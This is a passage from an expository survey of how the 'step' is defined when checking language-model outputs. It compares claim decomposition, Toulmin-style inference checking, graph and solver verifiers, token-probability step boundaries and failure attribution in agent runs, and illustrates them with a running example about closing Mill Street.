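Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DnDScore*, use an invented biography of Quentin Tarantino to show the problem. It calls him an influential director in 1930s cinema. Splitting gives three claims: he was a director, he worked in 1930s cinema, and he was highly influential in directing. Only the claim about the 1930s is false. If a model then adds context to each claim, the first becomes "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", and the other two also include the false decade, so the score falls from two out of three to zero. If the model instead adds context before splitting, it may insert a phrase such as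 "an American filmmaker" into several sentences to identify Tarantino, and each repetition yields another true claim that raises the score.

DnDScore keeps two versions of every claim, a short one and a longer one with its context restored. The checker receives both, along with a reference document, and judges only whether the short version is true. The longer version is labelled as context and identifies who or what the claim is about. In one example, the short claim is that a Mexican wrestler, Fuerza Guerrera, began his wrestling career. The longer version wrongly gives him another wrestler's legal name. A checker rejected the longer version when judging it alone, but with DnDScore it accepted the short claim, which is true.

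The method greatly affected scores for the same biographies that Wanner and colleagues had used. Judging short claims alone gave 33.0%, and judging the longer versions alone gave 46.0%. DnDScore gave 51.6% when one prompt produced both versions of each claim. It gave 61.5% when a model restored the context of each sentence before splitting it and the checker saw that whole sentence as context. Scores varied far more across these methods than across faithful decompositions.

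Higher scores aren't necessarily more accurate, however. With the context, the checker changed 17.0% of its verdicts on short claims, nearly all from false to true. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze attribute this to clearer references, and their examples support that explanation. But the context line often states the claim being tested, and a small model like the one they used may treat it as evidence. They don't compare the changed verdicts with human ones, so it is hard to say how much of the rise comes from more accurate verdicts.

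Metropolitansky and Larson test how much context a claim needs by writing a second version with as much context as possible, looking for evidence on both, and seeing whether the verdicts differ. Suppose a podcast guest, John Smith, supports government regulation of electric vehicles, and the extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations". The claim leaves out electric vehicles, so if a search finds Smith opposing regulation in health care, the checker will call it false. By contrast, "the court" that halted the Florida recount needs no further description, because it can only be one court.

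A checker can also keep the context attached and score it separately. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) divides a fact into a core statement and qualifiers. In its example, the core is that France has a population of 64.5 million, and the qualifiers are that the figure is for 2026 and leaves out the overseas departments. The checker sees everything together but marks which part is wrong, so a wrong year counts as one wrong unit out of three rather than making the whole claim wrong. On 157 biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.092 when each fact counted as a single unit. The comparison favours small units somewhat, because the human scores were also shares of atomic facts.

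*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) returns to the sentence as the default unit. The system maps the links between the things a sentence mentions. If the map is connected and compact, the system judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise, it judges each link separately, using the full sentence as context. This keeps the context and avoids needless splitting, but a short sentence with a correct name and a wrong date can still get a single verdict.

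### Mill Street as claims

Without its recommendation, the Mill Street advice can be split into five claims. Suppose the evidence contradicts only the 20% figure:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The city held a trial closure of Mill Street last year. | Supported |
| Visits to Mill Street rose by 20% during the trial. | Not supported |
| The shops on Mill Street earned more during the trial. | Supported |
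| Closing Mill Street costs the city £300,000. | Supported |
| Closing Mill Street would pay for itself within three years. | Supported |

The score is 4 out of 5, or 80%, but other decompositions that are also faithful to the text give different scores. Another decomposer might reasonably treat the trial and the rise as one claim, "Visits to Mill Street rose by 20% during last year's trial closure", and get 3 out of 4, or 75%. A third might separate "visits rose", which is true, from the size of the rise, and get 5 out of 6, or 83%.

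This is still an improvement on checking whole sentences, because the checker now singles out the wrong figure in its sentence. But the table contains neither of the faulty inferences, because the decomposition dropped the words that expressed them, "so" and "therefore". The shops may have earned more, perhaps because a rival shopping centre was shut that month, and the city may expect to recover its money from a source the advice doesn't mention. Both claims would then be true despite the bad reasons given for them, and the advice would score 5 out of 5 once the writer corrected the 20% figure.

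A decomposer that preserves relations, like the one by Magomere and colleagues, might add the claim "The shops earned more because visits rose". That would help, since evidence could refute it. But the claim is about what caused the earnings, and it could be true even if a rise in visits isn't enough to show that earnings went up. For "therefore" there is no cause to extract, because a cost of £300,000 doesn't make a closure pay for itself. To find that error, the checker has to test whether the conclusion follows from the claims before it.

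## A step as one inference

A step can also be a single inference, consisting of one conclusion and the premises it rests on, even if they are many pages apart. Suppose a text says that visits to the shops on Mill Street rose, so the shops earned more. The checker judges whether the rise in visits is a good reason to believe that earnings rose, not whether they actually did. Words like "so" and "therefore" mark the inferences to check.

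### Toulmin's layout

The best-known description of a step as one inference comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In his standard example, set out in ICAR's *Layout of Argument (Toulmin)*, someone claims that Harry is a British subject and, when asked for support, offers the data that Harry was born in Bermuda. A challenger can accept this and still ask how Harry's birthplace supports the claim. The answer is the warrant, that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. Toulmin wrote that warrants "authorise the sort of step to which our argument commits us" (quoted in *Toulmin's Warrants*, 2002).

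The full layout adds a qualifier such as "presumably", a rebuttal that names exceptions, and backing for the warrant, here the law on nationality. Writers normally state the data and leave out the warrant, as Spinuzzi notes in a summary of the book, so a checker often has to supply it.

Toulmin thought of the warrant as a licence to infer rather than an unstated premise, and there is a good reason for the distinction. Even if the rule about Bermuda is added to the premises, the reader still needs a reason to go from the longer list to the conclusion, and adding that reason to the list raises the same question again. However many claims the checker has judged, it must therefore also judge whether the conclusion follows from them.

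Any piece of data can be challenged. It then becomes a claim that needs its own data, such as Harry's birth certificate, so a long argument is a network of small ones.

### Arguments as graphs

Researchers draw this network as a directed acyclic graph. The nodes are claims, and an arrow (an edge) runs from each premise to the conclusion that depends on it. "Acyclic" means the arrows never form a loop, so no claim ends up supporting itself. A step is one node and the arrows that lead into it.

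*Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) orders the nodes of the graph so that each one comes after everything it depends on. A language model then checks the nodes in that order, using premises it has already accepted, and stops at the first failure.

One of their examples is a word problem about Mario, who has six dogs and wants snowshoes for them at $12 a pair. The solution says that six dogs have 24 legs, that each pair is for one leg, and that Mario therefore needs 24 pairs, for $288. But a pair covers two legs, so he should pay $144. Their graph for this solution has six nodes: three facts from the problem, then 24 legs, 24 pairs and $288. The solution's false assumption that a pair covers one leg is the warrant for the arrow from 24 legs to 24 pairs, not a node. A model accepted the solution when it read the whole thing at once, but when it checked one paragraph at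 a time, it rejected the paragraph that made that inference.

The method works best when the structure is known in advance. Fang and colleagues tested it on number triangles, where each row contains the sums of neighbouring numbers in the row above. They changed a digit in one of the sums in about half the triangles. They scored the checkers by F1, which here combines the share of correct solutions accepted with the share of faulty ones in which the checker found the first error. With eight starting numbers, and so 28 additions, their largest model scored 49.5 when it read the whole calculation, even though they told it to examine every equation. It scored 98.1 when it judged one addition at a time. The two methods did about equally well when there was only one addition to check.

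### Finding the premises

A number triangle shows which sums depend on which, but most reasoning doesn't, so someone has to find the premises of each step. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, define them as the smallest set of earlier steps that makes a step checkable. If F(s | P) is 1 when a checker can verify step s from the set P alone, and 0 when it can't, then P must satisfy two conditions:

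F(s | P) = 1

F(s | P without p) = 0, for every p in P

The first condition rules out missing premises, and the second rules out unnecessary ones. The first matters more in practice, because a missing premise can make a sound step look unsupported, while an extra one just gives the checker a little more to read. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore cared most about recall, the share of true premises that a model finds. The larger models they tested reached about 90% or more on mathematics problems.

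Their procedure then makes three checks. First, a model looks for a calculation error in the step by itself. It then judges whether the step follows from its premises, without access to the rest of the solution. Finally, a program follows the arrows to look for sound steps that rest on a faulty one, which they call accumulation errors. This label clarifies the status of steps after the first error, which removes one reason for stopping at that error.

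Compared with reading everything so far, this procedure raised GPT-4o's accuracy in classifying steps by between 4 and 11 percentage points on four sets of problems, although the smallest Llama model lost 5 points on one set. The largest gain was on accumulation errors. With Llama-3.1-70B, the share of these errors detected in wrong solutions to grade-school problems rose from 12% to 57.5%. Some of that gain arises because the program can work out accumulation errors from the graph, so the model doesn't have to recognise them. False alarms also increased, as the share of correct steps recognised as correct fell from 96.8% to 88.8%.

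Fang and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably pick out premises in looser prose. For ordinary written solutions, they check one paragraph at a time and show the checker all the earlier ones. On 1,000 competition problems from ProcessBench, a mid-sized model scored 49.4 when it read whole solutions, 66.5 with the minimal premises of Mukherjee and colleagues, and 72.7 when it checked each paragraph with all the earlier text. The 66.5 comes from Mukherjee and colleagues' own report, so differences in prompts may explain part of the gap.

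The best-performing version hardly uses a graph. It checks each paragraph in the order written, with all the earlier text as context, which is close to treating a step as text between two marks. Its success is good evidence for checking a solution in order, but weaker evidence that the unit should be a single inference. Across the experiments, checking in pieces also cost roughly three to ten times as much as a single reading.

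### Writing out what the author left out

Listing the earlier steps that a conclusion depends on still leaves out whatever the author never wrote down. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, makes the checker supply it. A step with conclusion a is valid if there are three sets of statements such that

Γ ∪ Σ ⊢ a, using the background T

The sign ⊢ means "rigorously entails", in the informal sense that mathematicians use. Γ is the local context, the set of statements from the proof itself. Some may be implicit, and all must still be in force, so an assumption made for one case can't be used after that case ends. Σ is outside knowledge, such as a theorem from the literature. T is the set of facts and rules too trivial to mention, such as the laws of arithmetic. Every statement in the three sets must also be true or properly established.

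Sun illustrates this with the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. One step cites the rule that if the square of an integer is even, then so is the integer, and concludes that a certain number a is even. The local context, which the step doesn't mention, is that a is an integer and a² is even. The outside knowledge is the rule, which serves as Toulmin's warrant.

The definition also distinguishes a faulty inference from one that relies on a false statement. One of the faulty proofs in the study cites a general rule about how a certain number doubles when one space covers another twice. The proof applies the rule correctly, but the rule is not true in general. The conclusion therefore follows from the three sets, but the step is still invalid because one of the sets contains a false statement.

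Sun turned the definition into a procedure for an AI agent:

1. The agent divides the proof into small deductions and marks each one open.
2. It picks an important open step and writes it out in detail, listing the three sets. It must keep the author's conclusion and the author's route, so it can't rescue a step by finding a different proof.
3. It marks the step verified only if the detailed version is complete and every outside statement has a proof or a precise source.
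4. It marks the step flawed only if it can point to something specific, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem. A separate review then decides whether the flaw is real, and reopens the step if it isn't.
5. If a step turns out to contain several moves, the agent splits it and checks the parts separately.

The agent accepts the proof when every step is verified and rejects it once the review confirms a flaw. It also rejects the proof after five consecutive rounds without progress, so a rejection may simply mean that the agent couldn't fill a gap. A formal proof checker such as Lean would require the missing detail in code, but Sun's agent writes ordinary mathematical prose.

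The test used 21 AI-written proofs from FirstProof, a set of research-level problems, and experts had already judged 11 of them valid and 10 invalid. To get credit for an invalid proof, a method also had to identify a faulty step. The figures are averages over three runs with the same underlying model, GPT-5.4:

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
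| Whole proof, direct prompt | 8.33 | 7.67 |
| Whole proof, strict prompt in a coding agent | 7.33 | 8 |
| Sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 |
| Steps written out with the three sets | 8 | 10 |

When it read whole proofs, the model caught about 8 of the 10 invalid ones. The step method rejected all 10, but it also failed to verify three valid proofs because each relied on a convention that specialists leave unstated. One proof concerned a subgroup of a semisimple Lie group, a kind of continuous symmetry group. Researchers in that area take such groups to be linear, which roughly means that matrices can represent them, but the general definition doesn't require it. The agent did not add this assumption and could not finish the check. The other two proofs divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix, which are positive in the usual applications but could be zero under the stated condition. Toulmin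 had argued that standards of reasoning can vary between fields, and here the checker applied the general standard to proofs written for specialists.

The most useful comparison for defining a step is with the version that read proofs sentence by sentence. It had the same review of suspected flaws and could also split steps, but it wrote a plain analysis instead of listing the three sets. It also judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. Listing the premises led to one more correct judgment on invalid proofs and one fewer on valid proofs, but 21 proofs are too few to tell much from that difference. The study is better evidence for checking proofs in pieces than for this definition of a step. Even the advantage over reading whole proofs is uncertain, because Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 correctly when Sun just asked it to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that the model had learned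 from published FirstProof material.

### Giving the move to a solver

A program can also test whether a conclusion follows if the step is first translated into logic. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in ReasonDiag, a tool that displays a model's reasoning and marks likely errors. ReasonDiag treats each sentence as a step, skips sentences with nothing to check and finds the premises of the rest using Mukherjee and colleagues' method. A search tool then looks for evidence on factual claims, while a language model translates premises and conclusions into formulas for Z3, a logic solver.

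In their example, a model must work out how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. It dates the launch to 1992 and subtracts 1992 from 2025. The launch was in 1990, so the factual check should flag the date. The subtraction is reasonable given the 1992 date, so the logical check should not flag it.

On 13 long reasoning traces, ReasonDiag found 80% of the faulty sentences, compared with 66% for GPT-5 with a simple prompt. But only about 31% of ReasonDiag's flags were right, compared with 43% of GPT-5's. The designers accepted more false alarms to catch more errors, and they say the solver flags any small leap or unstated assumption. Both are common in ordinary writing. They have not tested the tool on legal argument or creative writing, where people may disagree about what counts as an error.

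*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the translation by restricting what the model can write. The system solves logic puzzles, and on each turn the model must assert exactly one fact in a fixed format, such as that Alice's pet is the cat. A program keeps a grid of the remaining possibilities. It rejects any assertion that contradicts the grid. Otherwise, it updates the grid and fills in any facts that now follow.

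SymStep checks whether claims are compatible with the clues, so a guess can pass as a deduction. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol have a cat, a dog and a fish between them, and the only clue is that Alice doesn't have the dog. The program accepts "Alice has the cat" because it is consistent with the clue. But the claim doesn't follow, since Alice may have the fish. The paper acknowledges that an invented claim can pass if it is consistent with the grid.

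The system still solved 12 of 14 puzzles with a small Claude model, and all 14 when the program also suggested which unknown to work on next. In a test on six puzzles, the model solved every puzzle in three runs with the suggestions alone, and 72% when the program rejected contradictions but made no suggestions. The failures came from repeating steps without making progress, so suggesting what to work on next helped more on these puzzles than catching errors.

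### When the flag concerns the reconstruction

The strongest objection to using inferences as units is that the checker partly writes the argument it judges, since almost any inference becomes valid if the checker may add the right premise. "Visits rose, so the shops earned more" is valid once someone adds "whenever visits rise, shops earn more", but the error is now in a claim that the author never made. A checker has to add something, or it will reject most ordinary reasoning. The definition doesn't specify how much to add, and Sun acknowledges that the line between trivial and nontrivial detail is adjustable.

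Sun's records include an example of this going wrong. The agent did verify the proof about Lie groups in a run where it received the missing assumption and a sketch of the solution, but it first marked one step as flawed because a published theorem seemed to contradict it. The review found that the theorem concerned a different construction from the one in the proof, and the agent withdrew its objection.

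In another test, Sun ran the agent ten times on part of a faulty proof, and it rejected the proof nine times. But it justified the rejection by saying that a step contradicted something established earlier, which is the purpose of a proof by contradiction like this one. The step was faulty for a different reason, so the agent's explanation would have misled an author trying to fix it.

A mistaken reconstruction can also spread along the arrows. In one ReasonDiag trace, an early step contained the true claim that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers. The search tool found a similar but different statement and wrongly counted it as a refutation, and the system then flagged a run of 18 sentences. Across all the traces, about 44% of the false alarms had spread in this way from an earlier one. The graph at least lets a person trace such a group of false alarms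 back to a single sentence and dismiss them together.

Some systems require the writer to list the premises of each step so that no one has to reconstruct them. This helps if the writer is a model that will follow the format, though it can list the wrong premises. For a finished essay, the fairest way to flag a gap is probably to show the author the missing premise and ask whether they meant it.

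### Mill Street as inferences

The Mill Street advice contains three inferences. The right-hand columns show a warrant that would connect each conclusion to its premises, and a verdict on the move:

| Premises | Conclusion | Missing warrant | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits rose by 20% during the trial. | The shops earned more. | Extra visitors spend money, and other customers don't spend less. | Does not follow |
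| The shops earned more. Closing the street costs the city £300,000. | The closure would pay for itself within three years. | The city receives at least £100,000 a year of the extra earnings. | Does not follow |
| The closure would pay for itself within three years. | The city should close Mill Street to cars. | A city should generally make changes that pay for themselves. | Acceptable, but the premise is unsupported |

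Each faulty move now has its own verdict, and the writer can see from the missing warrants what to add or prove. The recommendation opens the paragraph but is checked last, because everything else supports it. Mukherjee and colleagues would call it an accumulation error, since the move itself is reasonable and the fault is in an earlier step.

The first verdict is open to dispute, because a lenient checker could accept that more visits generally mean more spending and ask the writer only to add "presumably". The second inference is harder to defend, since the advice mentions no tax or fee that would bring the shops' money to the city. If there is one, the writer can fix the inference by mentioning it.

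None of these verdicts depends on the 20% figure. The first inference would be just as weak with the true figure of 12%, and a checker that judged only inferences would not detect the error. Detecting it requires looking up the visitor counts, just as ReasonDiag has to look up the date of the Hubble launch.

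## A step as a decision: plans and agent runs

A step can be treated as a decision, with a new step beginning wherever the system could have done something different, regardless of layout or grammar. An agent that books the wrong train, for example, has made a poor choice among the options open at the time, not a false claim or a faulty inference. A stretch with no real alternatives, such as copying out a formula, doesn't need to be judged separately.

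We can measure such points in a language model's output because the model draws each token from candidates with different probabilities. A token drawn at a probability of 0.3, unlike one drawn at 0.99, was one of several plausible options.

### Cutting at improbable tokens

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveStep*, used these probabilities to divide solutions to mathematics problems into steps. They had a model write 30 solutions to each training problem, removed duplicates and recorded the probability of every token. They then ended a step at each of the least probable 2% of tokens. A PRM that reads the text up to that point therefore scores a choice just after the model has made it.

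Liu and colleagues took the 2% figure from a claim, which they credit to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that deep thinking makes up 2% of human thinking. A claim about human thinking is no reason to expect 2% of a model's tokens to be decisions.

They labelled the steps by sampling continuations, a method that Xiong and colleagues also used, with eight per step and a good label if any of them succeeded. This gave 388,000 training samples for mathematics. The rule is lenient. If each continuation succeeds with probability p, the chance of a good label is

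1 − (1 − p)⁸

If a step is labelled good when at least one of eight independent continuations succeeds, and each succeeds with probability p, the step gets that label with probability 0.996 when p is 0.5 and 0.83 when p is 0.2. A decision that cuts the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.2 will therefore usually get the same label as a harmless one, because the label only shows whether the model can still recover.

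The PRM can then guide a model as it writes. Whenever the probability of the most likely next token falls below the threshold, the PRM scores the leading candidates and picks the best. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, this raised one model's accuracy from 25.0% to 28.6%, a gain of 3.6 percentage points, or 18 problems. Liu and colleagues report the gain as 14.4%, which is relative to the starting accuracy. Two PRMs from other teams raised the same model to 27.6% and 27.8%, so the new one led them by only four or five problems. On grade-school problems, the new PRM raised accuracy from 77.1% to 79.5%, while the other two slightly lowered it. A version for code raised accuracy on two sets of programming problems, from 26.3% to 28.0% on one and from 19.2% to 19.9% on the other.

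Labelling also cost less than 70% of what it cost for either rival. Programs averaged 5.7 steps under this rule, compared with 14.4 lines.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the boundaries, because the PRMs also differed in their training data and in the models that produced it. Another test varied only where a trained PRM gives its scores. When choosing among 64 candidate solutions, one version was right 90.45% of the time with scores at the improbable tokens and 90.22% with scores at five random positions. The other version was right 85.82% of the time at the improbable tokens and 86.96% at random positions. The improbable tokens may still help in choosing what to train on, but at test time they were not consistently better than random positions.

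### What improbable tokens mark

Only 2.7% of the cuts fell at line breaks, because models are very confident when they write one. So a line break rarely marks a decision, but it can still be a good place to check, since the choices within the line have been made by then.

About 21% of the cuts fell inside mathematical expressions. In code, 80% fell in comments, although comments made up only 19% of the tokens. Most of these comments described plans for the lines that followed. This fits the decision view well, since the plan largely determines what the code will do. But conjunctions also included many low-probability tokens, and some of those may reflect only a choice of wording. If a model assigns equal probabilities to "so" and "therefore", the one it writes can have a low probability even though the choice doesn't matter.

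Entropy is a related measure that uses the probabilities of all the candidates, not just the one the model wrote:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is high when several candidates are about equally likely. A model can still write an improbable token where entropy is low. Suppose it gives one word a probability of 0.97 and another 0.03, and happens to write the second. AdaptiveStep may cut there because the written token is improbable, but the entropy is only about 0.13 with natural logarithms, compared with 0.69 for an even choice between two words.

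Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Believe Your Model*, compared several ways of ending a step, including at tokens with an entropy above 0.672. Their system measures the model's confidence over each step and inserts the word "wait" when confidence drops sharply, to make the model reconsider. These are the average accuracies on five sets of problems:

| Where a step ends | Right answers |
|---|---|
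| Blank line | 67.06% |
| Single line break | 65.95% |
| High-entropy token | 63.06% |
| Fixed windows of 256 to 2,048 tokens | 62.70% to 64.99% |

Splitting at blank lines did best, but the entropy rule was at a disadvantage. Cutting at every high-entropy token made the steps too short, so Yang and colleagues added a minimum length of 200, which makes the rule skip many of those tokens. The gap between the two rules ranged from 0.3 points on one mathematics competition to 5.3 on graduate-level science questions. The experiment measured correct answers, so the result is a reason not to interrupt a model at high-entropy tokens, but it doesn't show whether a checker would find more errors with steps that end there.

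A more basic objection is that a confident mistake creates no boundary. If a model has learned a false date, it will write that date with high probability, and the error will fall inside a unit that ends at some later, possibly harmless, choice. The checker can still reject the unit, but that won't isolate the error. The rule also needs token probabilities, which don't exist for an essay written by a person. A second model could supply them, but they would reflect that model's uncertainty rather than the author's choices.

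### Plans with preconditions

A plan in a formal planning language comes already divided into actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and effects, which change the situation. A program can check the plan by testing the preconditions of each action in turn and then applying its effects. Suppose an assistant plans a trip from an office that is 30 minutes from the station:

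| Action | Preconditions | Effects | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book the 14:00 train | A seat is free | The traveller has a ticket | Passes |
| Attend a meeting | The traveller is at the office | The time is 13:45 | Passes |
| Take a taxi to the station | The traveller is at the office | The traveller is at the station at 14:15 | Passes |
| Board the train | The traveller is at the station with a ticket by 14:00 | The traveller is on the train | Fails |

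The program rejects the last action, but the traveller can't fix the plan by boarding differently. The mistake was in the booking or the meeting, and the failed precondition doesn't show which.

A plan in prose usually leaves out preconditions, and it can describe the same trip at several levels of detail. "Catch the 14:00 train after the meeting" is a single coarse decision that contains the whole conflict. Splitting it into the four actions gives the checker more steps to mark as wrong, but each of the first three looks fine on its own. Splitting it further, into calling the taxi and finding the platform, adds steps without helping anyone find the conflict. The useful step size depends on which choices the planner could still change.

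In laboratory protocols, conditions that depend on earlier steps are hard to check. In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained a checker on biological procedures in which each step lists an action, the materials and settings such as a temperature. The checker takes the whole protocol as input and sorts errors into wrong actions, wrong materials, wrong settings and unmet conditions, such as a step that uses a sample no earlier step prepared. On 2,649 test protocols, it found 70% of the faulty steps, and 85% of its flags were correct. But for unmet conditions, it found the step and identified the type of error in only 49% of cases, the lowest rate of the four error types.

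The missed train is an error of this kind, since no action is wrong in itself. However, the checker was also trained on fewer unmet conditions (1,090) than wrong settings (4,879). Most of the errors came from deliberate changes to existing protocols, made with the help of language models, and no protocol had more than seven steps. Natural errors in longer procedures may be harder to find.

### Which decision lost the run

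An agent run is a plan that the system makes and carries out at the same time. The log usually divides it into turns, but a turn isn't necessarily a decision. In the coding runs collected for *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026), each turn contains the agent's reasoning, a short message, an action and its result. Runs averaged about 52 turns of more than 5,500 characters each, and the results made up about three quarters of the text. One turn can contain several decisions, and one decision can develop over several turns, so Wang and colleagues told annotators to mark an error only once the agent had settled on a flawed direction, not while it was considering hypotheses.

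To find the decision that lost a run, most researchers use a counterfactual test from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They take a mistake in a failed run and imagine correcting it, leaving everything before it unchanged and letting everything after it go correctly. If the run would then succeed, the mistake is decisive. If there are several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts:

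t* = the smallest t for which the run fails as it stands but succeeds with the mistake at step t corrected

In the train plan, either booking a 14:30 train or leaving the meeting at 13:20 would solve the problem. The booking comes first, but the plan alone doesn't show whether it was a mistake. If the meeting was already in the calendar, the assistant should have booked a later train. If the meeting came up afterwards, the booking was sensible, and the mistake was agreeing to stay until 13:45.

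Zhang and colleagues apply the test only to actions that someone has already judged to be mistakes, so it helps choose among mistakes but doesn't define one. The formal definition in *TrajAudit* leaves this condition out and requires only that some alternative would have led to success. Taken literally, it would count the booking as the mistake in both cases.

The test can also select a harmless error, because it lets everything after the corrected step go correctly. Suppose the assistant writes down the wrong station, corrects it, and then misses the train because of the meeting. Fixing the first slip and letting the rest go correctly produces a success, so the test selects that slip. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) avoids this by excluding any error that the agent repairs before the run ends. If a later check misses an error, the benchmark still attributes the failure to the step that introduced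 it.

Finding the decisive step is difficult even for experts. Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems and released them as the Who&When dataset. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. GPT-4o, a leading model when the dataset was made, could name the responsible agent in 53.5% of the runs and the exact step in 14.2%.

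These two results came from different methods. The model was best at naming the agent when it read the whole log at once, and best at finding the step when it read one step at a time. On runs of ten steps or fewer, the model found the right step about 13% of the time when it read the whole log, below the 19% expected from random guessing. On the longer runs, none of the methods found it more than 9% of the time.

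Newer systems do considerably better. *TrajAudit* hides results that seem irrelevant and lets a model retrieve them if needed. It found the exact step in 52.0% of 102 failed coding runs, and in 55.9% with a stronger model, compared with 30.4% for the best earlier methods. These runs were different from those in Who&When, so the results aren't directly comparable with the 14.2%.

The labels for the coding runs are also unusually well tested. Two annotators working separately reached an agreement of 0.78, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then corrected the marked step in 30 of the runs and let the agent continue, and all 30 succeeded. This supports the labels, but correcting a later step might also have saved some of the runs. A stricter test would also restart the agent from the same point without a correction, to see whether it sometimes succeeds anyway.

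The sample makes agreement more likely because it includes only runs that failed exactly one test. Wang and colleagues left out runs with several failures because these can make it hard to pick a single decisive step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which covers multi-agent systems, reports first-round agreement between experts on a similar scale: 0.72 on the responsible component and 0.64 on the step.

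The test also doesn't cover mistakes in successful runs. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found errors in 36.9% of successful runs by agents that search for and combine information. Leaving these errors out is reasonable if the aim is to explain a failure, but they matter if the verdicts will be used to train the agent, because the same mistakes could cause a failure next time.

### Where an error arises and where it shows

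The train plan fails at boarding, two or three actions after the mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When. They looked for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. In the Who&When runs, this fault typically appeared 18% of the way through, and the visible failure came a median of 5.5 steps later.

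Their starting point matched the human label for the decisive step in 40 of the 88 runs. It was earlier in 37, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the labelled step only acted on it. It was later in 11, mostly because the agents had repaired the labelled error and a different error caused the failure.

The findings depend heavily on one annotator, the AI model Claude, and Wang and colleagues give no figure for its agreement with people. But they also used a text search to find a problem in the dataset that doesn't depend on Claude's judgement. Of the 58 longer runs, 26 ended when a content filter blocked a call by the agent coordinating the others. In 25 of them, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25 runs, so some of the low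 scores on these runs may reflect doubtful labels.

A checker that reads forward and stops at the first thing it rejects will tend to find where an error shows rather than where it was made. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to correct for this in written reasoning by checking each block of text in two directions. They check whether the block follows from the problem and the earlier blocks (the incoming check) and whether it is a sound basis for the next one (the outgoing check).

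A block that passes the incoming check but fails the outgoing one is suspicious, though the fault could be in either block. The system splits both into smaller units and checks them again. If the conflict remains, a model proposes up to five possible sources across the whole solution, rewrites each to see whether the conflict disappears, and chooses the most likely.

Wang and colleagues compared this with Fang and colleagues' graph method on the number triangles described earlier, using the same model for both:

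| Starting numbers | Graph method | Two-way method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.4 | 98.4 |
| 4 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| 6 | 72.3 | 79.8 |
| 8 | 46.6 | 56.5 |

The advantage grows with the length of the calculation, as expected if errors in longer calculations can affect more steps before they become visible. On medical reasoning, the two-way method found the first error in 40.0% of faulty solutions with one model, compared with 27.6% for the graph method. But it accepted only 71.1% of correct solutions, compared with 81.8% for the graph method, so part of the gain came from reporting errors more often.

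The outgoing check covers only the next block. In the train plan, booking a 14:00 train is compatible with attending a meeting, and the conflict appears only after the taxi ride, so finding it depends on the later search across the whole plan. That search also mattered most in the experiments. On grade-school problems, removing the final choice among candidates lowered the share of first errors found from 68.1% to 44.9%, while removing the outgoing check lowered it to 58.9%.

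### Planted, missing and shared errors

Researchers can avoid disputes about where an error arose by inserting it themselves. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs made this way. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers inserted errors into successful runs and kept only those that then failed. The source of each failure is therefore known, though *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of the runs have more than one acceptable answer.

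However, planted errors may be too easy to recognise. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that programs that never compare one step with another could match or beat GPT-4.1 on datasets of planted errors. On a dataset that mixes planted and natural errors, a program that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall because it did better on the planted errors and worse on the natural ones. A high score on planted errors may therefore show only that a checker can recognise text that looks out of place.

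A missing action is harder to locate. *VERSE* (2026) tested a system on 1,354 coding-agent runs with a planted fault, and the system named the exact step in 36.9% of them. In 90 of the runs, the fault was that an essential edit had been deleted. The system named the exact step in only 4.4% of those, but came within one step in 87.8%. It probably chose a neighbouring step because the deleted edit left nothing in the log to point to. If the assistant forgets to check the calendar before booking, the decision that matters also leaves no text to judge.

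Two decisions can also cause a failure together. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, changes a step, reruns the agent from there many times and measures how the chance of failure changes. To divide blame among several steps, Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that adds the steps in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the outcome. In the train plan, neither the 14:00 booking nor the late meeting causes a problem alone, but together they make the traveller miss the train. Whichever is added second gets all the blame, so each gets half on average.

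Shah tested the method on artificial examples with known causes. In one, two steps were jointly responsible and a third was harmless, and the method scored them 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. In the traveller's case, assigning equal blame is more accurate than naming the earliest step, because the two decisions conflict with each other. Which decision to change still depends on whether a later train or a shorter meeting would be worse.

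## A step as what the checker can accept at once

The definitions so far place step boundaries in the output or in the process that produced it. In research on computer-checked proofs, a line counts as a step if the checker can derive it from the earlier lines without help. The same line can then be one step for a specialist and a gap for a student, so step size depends on the checker as well as the text.

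A proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, makes this definition exact. The user writes a line, and the program tries to connect it to what came before. If the program fails, the user adds lines in between until it can connect each line to what precedes it.

### Obvious inferences

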